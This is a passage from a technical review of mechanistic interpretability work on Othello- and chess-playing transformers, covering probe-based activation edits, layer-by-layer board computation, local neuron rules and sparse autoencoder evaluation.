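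The other observation concerns the size of the edit, which was the same for every position. When Karvonen tried a range of sizes for each move and kept one that worked, the success rate rose to about 98%. This is an upper limit, because the search uses the legal moves to select the size. He also tried a rule that needs no such knowledge. If $p$ is the probe's direction for the piece and $v$ the vector to subtract, the size

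$$s = \frac{x \cdot p - t}{v \cdot p}$$

brings the probe's score for the piece down to a chosen target $t$. With $t = -10$ this worked well, but it was 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a fixed size.

### Comparisons with random vectors and sparse autoencoders

Another test compares the probe's directions with other changes to the activations. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made several such comparisons in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation, with one token per square. Like Karvonen, they deleted the piece the network was about to move.

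Instead of sampling moves, they added up the probability that the network gives to every token that could continue a legal move. For a board $B$ with legal continuations $G_B$, this "legal move probability mass" is

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Without an edit, the network puts 0.997 of its probability on legal tokens for the original board and 0.410 on legal tokens for the board without the piece. Subtracting the probe's direction raised the second figure to 0.888, averaged over a set of about 498,000 interventions.

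Random vectors of the same length as the probe edits left the network's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. The size of the disturbance therefore cannot explain the probe edits' effect.

A probe's directions can also be used to add pieces to the encoded board. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5 with the white pawn on e4. Davis and colleagues subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7, and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5. The edited board matches the position after e2e4 e7e5, where the white pawn on e4 cannot move. After the edit, the network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

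Davis and colleagues also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that such features will allow more precise edits. The team trained one autoencoder for each layer, with 12,288 features for a running vector of 768 numbers. They got one set of directions by training a linear probe on the features and translating its weights back into the space of activations. They got another by taking the difference between the average features for positions with and without a given piece on a given square.

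Neither method worked, leaving the probability on legal moves at about 41%, almost the same as without an edit. With about 404,000 interventions, even this tiny improvement was statistically significant. Davis and colleagues think the methods failed because of how sparse autoencoders are trained. A sparse autoencoder learns whatever features reconstruct the activations well, and those features may combine unrelated pieces and squares. Probes trained on its features were also less accurate, classifying 88% of squares correctly compared with 95% for probes trained directly on the activations.

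Davis and colleagues also checked whether the network encodes a position similarly when different move orders lead to it, which could let one edit work for all of them. Activations from two move orders that reach the same position were more alike than activations from arbitrary positions. The difference in cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align, grew from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last. Arbitrary positions are an easy comparison, though, because two routes to the same position usually share most of their moves.

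### Edits at many layers

Researchers who rewrite the activations at every layer may be setting the network's output directly instead of giving it a new board to work with. The formal definition makes this concern more precise by requiring a $Z$ through which all information from the input must pass. In a transformer, the vectors of all tokens at one layer meet this requirement. Li and colleagues instead edited only the last token's vector, at five successive layers.

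Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply that editing several layers amounts to making several single-layer interventions at once. Each layer's activations contain a version of the board, and editing only one layer shifts the predictions in the right direction. The effect is weaker than when several layers are edited, because information about the real game still arrives from the unedited tokens.

Karvonen's single-layer results are better evidence. He deleted the piece at only one layer of the 8-layer Chess-GPT and measured how many of the model's moves were legal on the edited board.

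| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

One edit at the fifth layer works almost as well as edits at several layers, which reach 90.4%. An edit after the last layer barely changes the result from the 41.0% reached with no edit. The later layers evidently have to compute moves from the edited board, because if the pawn's direction acted directly on the output, for instance by lowering the score of the pawn's moves, an edit after the last layer should work too.

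*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports a similar pattern in Othello. The researchers chose two possible next moves in the same game. At a single layer, they edited the network's activations for the first move to match the board after the second, and measured how closely the output matched the network's normal output for the second board. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was about 99.5% accurate there.

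High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work. In the January 2026 preprint of their article, Davis and colleagues draw the same conclusion for chess, where probes were most accurate in later layers and edits were most effective in earlier ones.

The Othello experiments also included a single-layer network. A linear probe could recover most of its board and about 95% of its moves were legal, but editing the board did not change its predictions as expected. If the probe takes its activations after the only layer, the edit had little chance of working, because only a weighted sum separates those activations from the output, and a weighted sum cannot apply Othello's rule for legal moves. The failed edit would then be weak evidence that the network encodes a board without using it. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much like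 the full-size network.

Editing many layers still gives little evidence about which layer's version of the board matters. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may use information left over from earlier ones, or that the network may repair its computation after a disturbance. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several variants of Othello, edits all layers to get the strongest effect and warns that this "may over-intervene".

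### Unnatural activations

Adding a vector to the residual stream can produce activations that no game transcript would produce. The network's response might then show how it handles abnormal activations rather than how it normally chooses moves.

To some extent the test requires unusual activations, since ordinary ones cannot show whether the network uses the encoded board or the board merely accompanies its predictions. The outcome is also hard to explain as a malfunction, because there is no obvious reason why a damaged network's moves should be the legal ones on a board specified in advance.

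Davis and colleagues scaled their edit vectors to half the length of the normalised activations, and the network produced nonsense when the vectors were more than ten times that size. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the size of edits should decrease exponentially with input length to keep the output valid.

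Taking the added vector from a real run does not help either. Davis and colleagues added the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game, scaled to the same length as the probe's direction. The network then assigned only 0.550 of the probability to moves that were legal on the original board, and 0.620 to moves that were legal on the later one. But they added these activations to the existing ones instead of replacing them, so the network received a mixture of two positions. Six tokens are normally three plies in this notation, so the two positions also had different players to move. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of how the network would respond to a complete and natural set of activations for another board.

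Even if the network responded perfectly to edits, that would not show how much it relies on its board in ordinary games. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb, and they cite Othello-GPT as an example. Late in the game, single-layer edits had little effect, which the experimenters attribute to the network's use of surface statistics as fewer moves remain. But when Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in positions after move 30, the error fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Late in the game, the network may therefore have both a board that can influence its moves and other computations that usually make the board unnecessary.

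### Directions that work for other reasons

A successful edit might also do less than its label suggests. Subtracting "my pawn on c2" could just suppress that pawn's moves and leave the rest of the encoded position unchanged. This would explain much of the rise from 41% to 92%, but not the moves by other pieces that become legal only when the square is empty. In Othello, the error measure counts both newly legal moves that the network misses and old moves that it wrongly keeps, so suppression alone would not bring the error close to zero.

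It is harder to show that the probe has found the exact direction that the network uses. Suppose the network uses a direction $d$, and a researcher adds a different direction $d'$ at an angle $\theta$ to it. If both have length 1, then

$$\alpha d' = \alpha \cos\theta \; d + \alpha \sin\theta \; e,$$

where $e$ is perpendicular to $d$. If the later layers ignore $e$, the edit has the same effect as a smaller edit along $d$, and a larger $\alpha$ can make up for the difference. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a $\cos\theta$ of around 0.04 in size, which helps to explain why random vectors did so little in Davis and colleagues' experiment. It also makes random vectors a fairly weak control. A harder test would subtract the probe's direction for the wrong piece or the wrong square, at the same length.

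*MetaOthello* edited a network's encoded boards for one Othello variant using directions from probes trained on another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using the first variant's own probes, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

Overlap between probe directions may also explain one of Nanda and colleagues' results. As a test of whether the network uses information about flips when it chooses a move, they subtracted their probe's direction for "flipped by the latest move" from the activations. The error, measured against the board with a flipped disc turned back, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. But every disc flipped by the latest move belongs to the opponent of the player now to move, so the "flipped" direction may overlap with "yours", and subtracting it may change the disc's owner. Repeating the edit after removing any component of the "flipped" direction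 along "mine" and "yours" would help to separate the two explanations.

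## How the board is computed from the moves and turned into legal moves

To predict a legal move, Othello-GPT has to determine which squares are occupied, who owns each disc, and on which empty squares a move would outflank at least one opposing disc. Researchers have traced the first step fairly completely and the other two only in part. Most of them number the network's layers from 0 to 7, so layer 5 is the sixth.

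### Which squares are occupied

Apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied if its token appears anywhere in the transcript. A network can therefore mark the occupied squares by copying each move to all later tokens, and the attention heads in Othello-GPT's first layer do this.

Nanda and colleagues showed it from the network's weights alone. Each move $m$ enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding $E(m)$. When a later token attends to that move, head $h$ adds to the later token a multiple of

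$$\mathrm{played}_h(m) = E(m)\,V_h\,O_h,$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are two tables of the head's weights. Nanda and colleagues compared this vector with their probe's direction for "square $m$ is empty". Taking the closest match among the heads for each square, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, and −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A move on a square thus pushes all later tokens away from "empty" for that square. This first attention step raises the probe's accuracy on empty and occupied squares from 76.8% to 98.9%.

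A second test used activations instead of weights. Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that included a move on A4 and replaced that move with a different one, keeping each game legal. They measured how much each first-layer head contributed to the reading that A4 was occupied. Different heads were responsible depending on which player had moved there. Two of the eight heads attend only to the current player's moves and three only to the opponent's, so their attention alternates between odd and even moves.

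The latest move's token embedding already marks its square, so no attention head is needed for that move, according to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the longer report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024). Lin and colleagues found that one first-layer head carries over the move before the latest one, and another head carries over the move before that. A head that always attends the same number of moves back picks up only one player's moves, which is consistent with the alternating pattern. They saw this circuit in all 50 games they examined, but they only conjectured that other heads handle older moves, and they did not check whether the network also marks occupied squares in some other way.

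### Who owns each disc

After the first layer, a token can hold a record of who placed each disc, but flips often make that record wrong.

When discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", even a quiet move changes the labels on most of the board, because the player to move changes. For example, White's reply in the opening C4 C3 turns D4 white again.

| Square | Colour before and after White's C3 | Label before (White to move) | Label after (Black to move) |
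|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | empty, then white | empty | yours |
| C4 | black throughout | yours | mine |
| D4 | black, then white | yours | yours |
| D5 | black throughout | yours | mine |
| E4 | black throughout | yours | mine |
| E5 | white throughout | mine | yours |

Every disc already on the board switches label except D4, which White flipped. D4 was black when it was White's turn and is white now that it is Black's turn, so it is "yours" both times. The disc White just placed is also "yours".

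This means the network does not need the whole history of a disc to find its owner. If move $p$ was the last to place or flip the disc, and move $t$ is the latest move in the game, then without lost turns the label is

$$o = (-1)^{\,t-p+1},$$

with $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". C4 was last touched one move ago, which gives $+1$, and D4 was touched on the latest move, which gives $-1$.

The owner also follows from a simple sum. The two players' flips of any one disc must alternate, since a player can only flip a disc that the other one owns. Let $q$ be $+1$ if the player to move placed the disc and $-1$ if the opponent did, and let $n_{\text{me}}$ and $n_{\text{you}}$ count how often each player has flipped it. Then

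$$o = q + 2\,(n_{\text{me}} - n_{\text{you}}).$$

Attention heads that look only at one player's moves are well suited to collecting the two counts, though this use has not been demonstrated. It would fit a finding by Jim Maar (2025), cited in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, that the network has "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

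A probe that Nanda and colleagues trained to detect flipped discs shows that the network contains the information needed for such a sum. The probe's F1 score climbs gradually, from 75% at the earliest point they measured to 92% two layers later and 97% at its peak. Subtracting the "flipped" direction also changes the network's predictions, but the reason is unclear because that direction may overlap with the "yours" direction.

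### Sixty moves and eight layers

Both formulas take for granted that one knows which discs each past move flipped. Those flips depend on the board at the time, and that board depends on earlier flips. A person replaying the game would handle this by updating the board after every move:

$$B_t = U(B_{t-1}, m_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the board after move $t$, $m_t$ is the move itself and $U$ applies the rules.

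A transformer cannot work this way over a whole game. Suppose the vector for move $t-1$ contains the correct board $B_{t-1}$ after layer $l$. That information can reach the vector for move $t$ in layer $l+1$ at the earliest, so $B_t$ is not ready before then. Each move takes at least one layer, and a full game of 60 moves would need about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, and it needs some of them to choose the next move. Nanda and colleagues make this point about their "flipped" direction, which looks like one half of a step-by-step update even though the network has too few layers to carry out such updates over a whole game.

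A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that the finished boards of earlier moves become available only when the current token's own board should be finished as well. In the lower layers, the current token can therefore use only partly computed information from earlier tokens. This rules out a single component that works out all flips exactly, since such a component would need its own past results as input.

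The network could instead compute a rough board for every move at once and refine them all from layer to layer. The gradual rise in the "flipped" probe's accuracy fits this, as does the rise in accuracy for the board itself. The commenter also considered a network that completes one half of the board and then the other, but this would waste capacity whenever play stays within one region.

### Local rules for updating the board

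Lin and colleagues think that the rough board comes from many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. In the one they traced in detail, neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1 shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if A4 was the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied.

The working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* calls this rule a "mini-circuit". One of the rule's conditions is that an earlier move was on B4. Neuron 377 in layer 0 normally suppresses neuron 421. After a move on B4, three attention heads in layer 0 suppress neuron 377, so neuron 421 can fire.

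The rule makes sense for a line of four squares at the edge of the board. The opponent has just played on A4, which is legal only if the move outflanks at least one disc, and a row of occupied squares next to A4 is a likely place for that. If the opponent already had a disc on D4 and the other player had discs on B4 and C4, the move flips the discs on B4 and C4, so all three squares end up as "yours".

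But the rule does not check who owns any of these discs, or whether D4 is occupied. The move on A4 may have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 or C4 can still be "mine", and neuron 421 pushes the network's representation of the board toward the wrong owner. Lin and colleagues found that the network still reaches the correct owner in such cases but takes more layers to do so, evidently because other rules outweigh the mistaken one.

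They also took a linear probe trained on layer 6 and applied it after every layer. Its readings for individual squares went up and down repeatedly in layers 0 to 4, a pattern that a sum of many fallible rules would produce. Some of this movement could instead come from differences in how earlier layers encode the board, which makes the evidence a bit weaker. However, Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions.

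One traced rule is limited evidence for a claim about the whole board. The working note describes the existence of many similar mini-circuits as a natural hypothesis. Lin and colleagues likewise call the "bag of heuristics" their best guess and say they cannot rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

### From the board to legal moves

The evidence for local rules is broader in the second half of the network. Lin and colleagues define a "board pattern" as a line of discs that makes a move on a particular square legal, and they count 1,036 of them. Of these, 76 are for the four central squares, where players can never move. The other 960 are for the 60 playable squares, an average of 16 per square.

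The study treated each MLP neuron as an on-or-off detector and compared its state with the patterns present in 60,000 board positions. In the later layers, 610 neurons detected a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons tied to one move covered 75.2% of all patterns at the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single move, coverage was 90.6%. If these percentages include impossible patterns, the network's coverage of the possible ones is higher.

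Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In layer 7, it raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the layer 7 neurons even out the scores. In random games all legal moves are equally likely, so a move that outflanks discs in three directions should get the same probability as one that outflanks a single disc. A network that only added up the detected patterns would give the first move a higher probability.

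Some neurons respond mainly to the move number. Lin and colleagues call them clock neurons and think they adjust the probability the network gives certain squares. For example, a corner cannot be legal in the first few moves but is more likely to be legal later.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this work with a method that finds the rules without a person inspecting each neuron. For every neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions such as "is E2 yours?", to predict how strongly the neuron fires. The questions could cover the label of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited them to a depth of four questions. Each path that ends in a prediction of strong firing gives a readable rule, such as one square being empty, the next on the diagonal being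 "yours" and the one after that being "mine".

In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of a few board features, did worse. A neuron that responds to a long line of discs would need more questions than these trees allow, so some of the remaining neurons may follow rules too.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, across several layers at once, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or held them at their average activation, its performance fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7, which the trees could not explain well.

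This shows that the trees are good substitutes for the neurons. To test whether a neuron serves the particular rule its tree describes, the researchers picked two patterns for each of the 60 squares that each make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons that respond to the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the second was.

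| Effect on the legal move | Neurons' own pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Neurons' own pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

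The effect is specific, but the size of the contrast depends heavily on the measure. The roughly five- to tenfold contrast in the paper's abstract holds for the outer squares and the stricter thresholds, but the average drop in probability is only about twice as large for the neurons' own pattern.

The removal is also far from complete. In about 71% of the cases across all 60 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, and the network's most probable moves were still the legal ones 99.4% of the time. The 99.4% figure is not a sensitive measure, because illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them. Even so, the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that their trees don't capture.

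### Legal moves that precede the board

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the first layer after which their probe labelled all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's final output step to the activations after each layer and found the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

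In the first half of the game, the network usually finishes computing the board before the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, it sometimes finishes the legal moves first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on.

The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues loosened the test from all 64 squares to 90% of the board. It also remained when they required only the squares that make each legal move possible, which leaves out squares that may be irrelevant to a move, such as a distant corner. Shortcuts are therefore the likely explanation. Late in the game, few squares are empty, and each empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. A network could do well by checking whether a square is empty and combining that with something simple, such as whether the player's own discs surround it.

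The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues do not determine whether training put little pressure on the network to finish computing the board where shortcuts suffice, or whether the network developed the shortcuts because the board is hard to compute after so many moves.

Editing the encoded board still changes the predictions after move 30, however, so the later layers still use it, and the early layers do not necessarily determine the final predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simple circuits may produce a first set of moves, which the network then refines using the board.

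### Local rules and the board representation

"World model" and "bag of heuristics" mostly describe different things. The world model here is the board encoded in the activations, and the heuristics are local rules that compute that board and use it. The rule for A4 shifts the activations along the same directions that linear probes use to read the board. Many of the neurons in layers 5 and 6 take those directions as their input. Decision trees predicted the neurons' activity about as well from the board that a probe read out of the network as from the true board.

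The accounts do conflict when a rule goes directly from the transcript to a legal move without using the board. The shortcuts late in the game may be such rules.

People also disagree over whether a long list of local rules counts as an algorithm. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post compared such a list to an ordinary program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops. The processor running that program performs a long series of local checks. If they all ran at once, as they would in a transformer, an observer could easily take them for unrelated rules. On this view, the question is whether a short description could generate the whole list.

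The part of Othello-GPT that computes legal moves looks a lot like the actual rule, written out case by case. Othello's rules define all 960 legal-move patterns in one sentence, and neurons in the middle and later layers detect most of them. Using a separate detector for each place on the board is not obviously wasteful, because a transformer that applied one general check would still have to repeat it for every square.

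The rule for A4, by contrast, is not a special case of the flipping rule. It doesn't take into account who owns the discs, and it is sometimes wrong. If most of the board computation consists of rules like this, the network arrives at the right board by combining approximations that correct each other's errors, and there may be rare positions where they fail to. Lin and colleagues suggest looking for such positions among Othello-GPT's few illegal predictions.

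### Computing a chess board

Chess is somewhat easier because a move normally changes only two squares. How much a network has to work out depends on the notation. After "Nf3" in PGN, the network can record a knight on f3, but it still has to work out which square the knight left, based on where the player's knights were and which of them could reach f3. UCI notation gives both squares but not the piece, so the network has to work out the piece instead. If a knight moves from g1 to f3 and later to d4, the network has to trace it back to g1, where a knight starts the game, to identify it.

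Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN games computes its representation of the board. Mei notes that earlier research had found linear representations of the board in such networks without explaining how they arise.

Attention patterns offer some indirect evidence for the UCI case. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, examined the 144 attention heads of Toshniwal and colleagues' chess network, averaging each head's attention over the first ten moves of 1,000 Lichess games. Twenty heads attended to the full moves of either the current player or the opponent, much like the alternating heads in Othello-GPT. Others attended only to starting squares or only to destination squares. Nearly all of these regular patterns were in the first nine of the twelve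 layers.

Such heads could supply what a network needs to update a board, but Davis and Sukthankar deliberately set aside the question of board state. Averaging over many games also hides any attention that depends on the position, and tracing a particular piece would require such attention. A regular pattern may partly reflect the notation, in which the same player's starting square appears every four tokens.

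Davis and Sukthankar also applied the network's output step after each layer, as Nanda and colleagues had done in Othello. Plausible moves appeared early. In one example, where the network had to choose a destination for the bishop on c1, its final choice of e3 was already visible after the second layer. By the ninth layer, the scores for all tokens closely resembled the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92, though the top move often settled only in the last three layers. Davis and Sukthankar could not determine what the final five layers contribute, but suggest they may be involved in longer-term strategy.

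## Finding features without labels

Researchers train a probe on labels they choose, so it can't find a feature that no one has thought to label. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT did badly because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white, and they worked once Nanda replaced those labels with "mine" and "yours". Sparse autoencoders learn features from the activations alone, without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

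Board games are a good test of this method because a program can list many of the features an autoencoder should find, such as "knight on f3", and check the learned features against them.

### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a vector of activations $x$ into a list of feature activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

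$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

In Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, $x$ has 512 entries. The list $f(x)$ is the sparse code. It is usually much longer than $x$, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training minimises the average of

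$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the original ones. The second grows with the total activity in the code, so activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

The sparsity term makes sense if only a few of a network's features matter for any one input. Chess fits this well, because 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 statements like "a white knight stands on f3", but at most 32 of them are true at once.

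### Nine board features out of 180

An early test on Othello was discouraging. In a 2024 research report, which Cao and colleagues cite, a team trained its own Othello-GPT and then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations after layer 6. The team measured how well single features could detect each combination of a square and a label (mine, yours or empty) by AUROC, the probability that a score is higher in a random case where the label applies than in a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the team required more than 0.9.

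Linear probes passed for 180 of the 192 combinations, all except the 12 for the central squares, while the autoencoder had a passing feature for only nine. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is the easiest thing to work out about the board. The best feature for telling the players' discs apart scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip. So the autoencoder found almost nothing that depends on working out flips.

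The set-up was weak in several ways. The network had trained on only 640,000 games and predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for Li and colleagues' version. The autoencoder used the same weights for encoding and decoding. The count rose to 33 with separate weights and earlier layers. But poor training can't be the whole explanation, because another group reported very similar results for layer 6 of Li and colleagues' network.

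Looking for one feature per square may also have been the wrong test. One feature seemed to respond when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs. If such runs are common, the sparsity term penalizes a single feature for the run less than five features for its squares. An autoencoder could then represent much of the board with features that each cover several squares, and still fail the test.

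### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues separated these two possibilities in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on activations after the sixth layer of Othello-GPT and the 8-layer Chess-GPT. They scored the autoencoders against sets of board properties. A property $g$, such as "there is a knight on f3", is a function that gives 1 or 0 for any position.

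A feature counts as "on" if it exceeds some fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data. Write $\phi_{i,t}$ for this on/off version of feature $i$. The coverage of a set of properties $G$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t,\,i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

This measure takes the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each property and averages these scores across properties. It resembles the earlier test but gives partial credit.

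Board reconstruction lets features work together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers first listed the features that are at least 95% precise for each property, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that a property holds whenever any of its listed features is on. Comparing the predicted board $P_t(x)$ with the true board $b(x)$ over the test positions $D$ gives

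$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_t F_1\big(P_t(x);\, b(x)\big).$$

Suppose five features each detect a pawn on e4 together with a different arrangement of other pieces, and each is on in a different fifth of the positions with that pawn. Each feature has perfect precision but misses 80% of those positions, so its F1 score is 0.33. Coverage for the pawn is therefore 0.33, while reconstruction is perfect because one of the five is on whenever the pawn is there.

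| Best result for the board | Coverage, Othello | Coverage, chess | Reconstruction, Othello | Reconstruction, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The large gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the autoencoders learned most of the board, mainly as combinations of pieces. The size of the gap in chess is uncertain, because an appendix gives the best autoencoder only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

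The scores leave out empty squares and chess pieces on their starting squares. An autoencoder on the first layer of Chess-GPT, where probes find very little of the board, scores 0.01 for reconstruction under these rules, but 0.52 if pieces on their starting squares count.

Linear probes remain more accurate, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations. Part of the gap may come from the reconstruction rule, which treats features as on or off, while a probe can weigh every number in the activations. But Davis and colleagues found that linear probes were also less accurate on autoencoder features than on the activations, so the autoencoder probably loses some information.

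*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares autoencoders with probes on Othello-GPT and favours autoencoders because they separate compositional features more robustly, while probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. This is compatible with probes doing better on coverage and reconstruction, because those metrics measure classification, which probes are trained to do.

One of the autoencoder's features is active when a knight is on e2 or e7. The researchers think it may detect an opponent's knight on the e-file one square from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. If so, the autoencoder picked up the mine/yours encoding without anyone specifying it.

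### Strategic features and the untrained baseline

For chess, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also scored properties that matter for strategy. Coverage varied widely, as did the scores of autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of the network.

| Property for the player to move | Linear probe | Autoencoder coverage | Coverage on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
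| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Attacks major pieces with a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The coverage of 0.96 for "has a queen" is weak evidence of learned board knowledge, because the untrained network reaches 0.93. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a feature that tracks the length of the transcript does nearly as well. En passant is much better evidence, because features from the untrained network are almost no help in identifying it. The perfect score for check is harder to interpret, since PGN normally marks a check with a plus sign and the network may simply carry that sign forward.

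### Penalising the number of features

The usual sparsity term has a side effect. It depends on how strongly features fire, so training pushes their activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction. What researchers want to keep small is the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues' method, p-annealing, replaces the penalty with

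$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s},$$

where the exponent $p_s$ starts at 1, stays there for a while, and then falls to 0.2 over the training steps $s$. At $p = 1$, one feature with activation 4 costs as much as four features with activation 1. At $p = 0.2$, the single feature costs about 1.3 and the four together still cost 4, so the penalty has become close to a count. Training with a low exponent from the beginning tends to get stuck in poor solutions, which is why the exponent falls gradually. The method also adjusts $\lambda_s$ along the way, because the penalty would otherwise change strength as the exponent falls.

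Standard autoencoders trained this way had about the same coverage as gated autoencoders, which determine separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, and need 50% more computation per pass. Comparisons with the known boards also showed differences that the usual measures missed. Autoencoders with 8,192 features did no better than those with 4,096 on sparsity or on how well the network predicted moves from the rebuilt activations, but they scored higher on coverage and reconstruction.

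Running the network on rebuilt activations is a limited causal test that shows whether the code as a whole keeps the information that later layers use. The study did not change individual features and check whether the network's moves changed accordingly, so its labels describe only when each feature is active.

### Tracing a flipped disc through features

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used features to follow a computation from layer to layer. They trained a small Othello-GPT with six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They then trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, rather than on the residual stream, so that they knew which component produced each feature.

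For attention the tracing is simple, because once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature with strength $w_k$ and direction $d_k$ is active at token $j$, its contribution through head $h$ to a later feature $Y$ at token $i$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\; e_Y\, W^h_O W^h_V\, (w_k d_k),$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W^h_V$ and $W^h_O$ are the head's weights and $e_Y$ is the encoder's row for $Y$. An MLP is not linear, so He and colleagues use an approximation. Their MLP neurons multiply their input by a gate that depends on the same input. Holding every gate at its actual value makes the rest linear, and each earlier feature then gets its share.

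In the main example, White has just flipped one black disc on a diagonal. The last three moves, by White, Black and White, are next to each other on that diagonal. Attention heads in layer 0 retrieve these moves and add information about who played each one. The MLP in layer 1 combines this information like an AND gate, activating a feature for the flipped disc.

A feature in the attention output of layer 2 then combines information from three tokens to represent a local part of the board. One head reads from White's earlier move that a disc is still white, and another reads from Black's move that three squares are black. Information about the newly flipped disc comes from the current token. This is an example of a token using partly computed boards from earlier moves.

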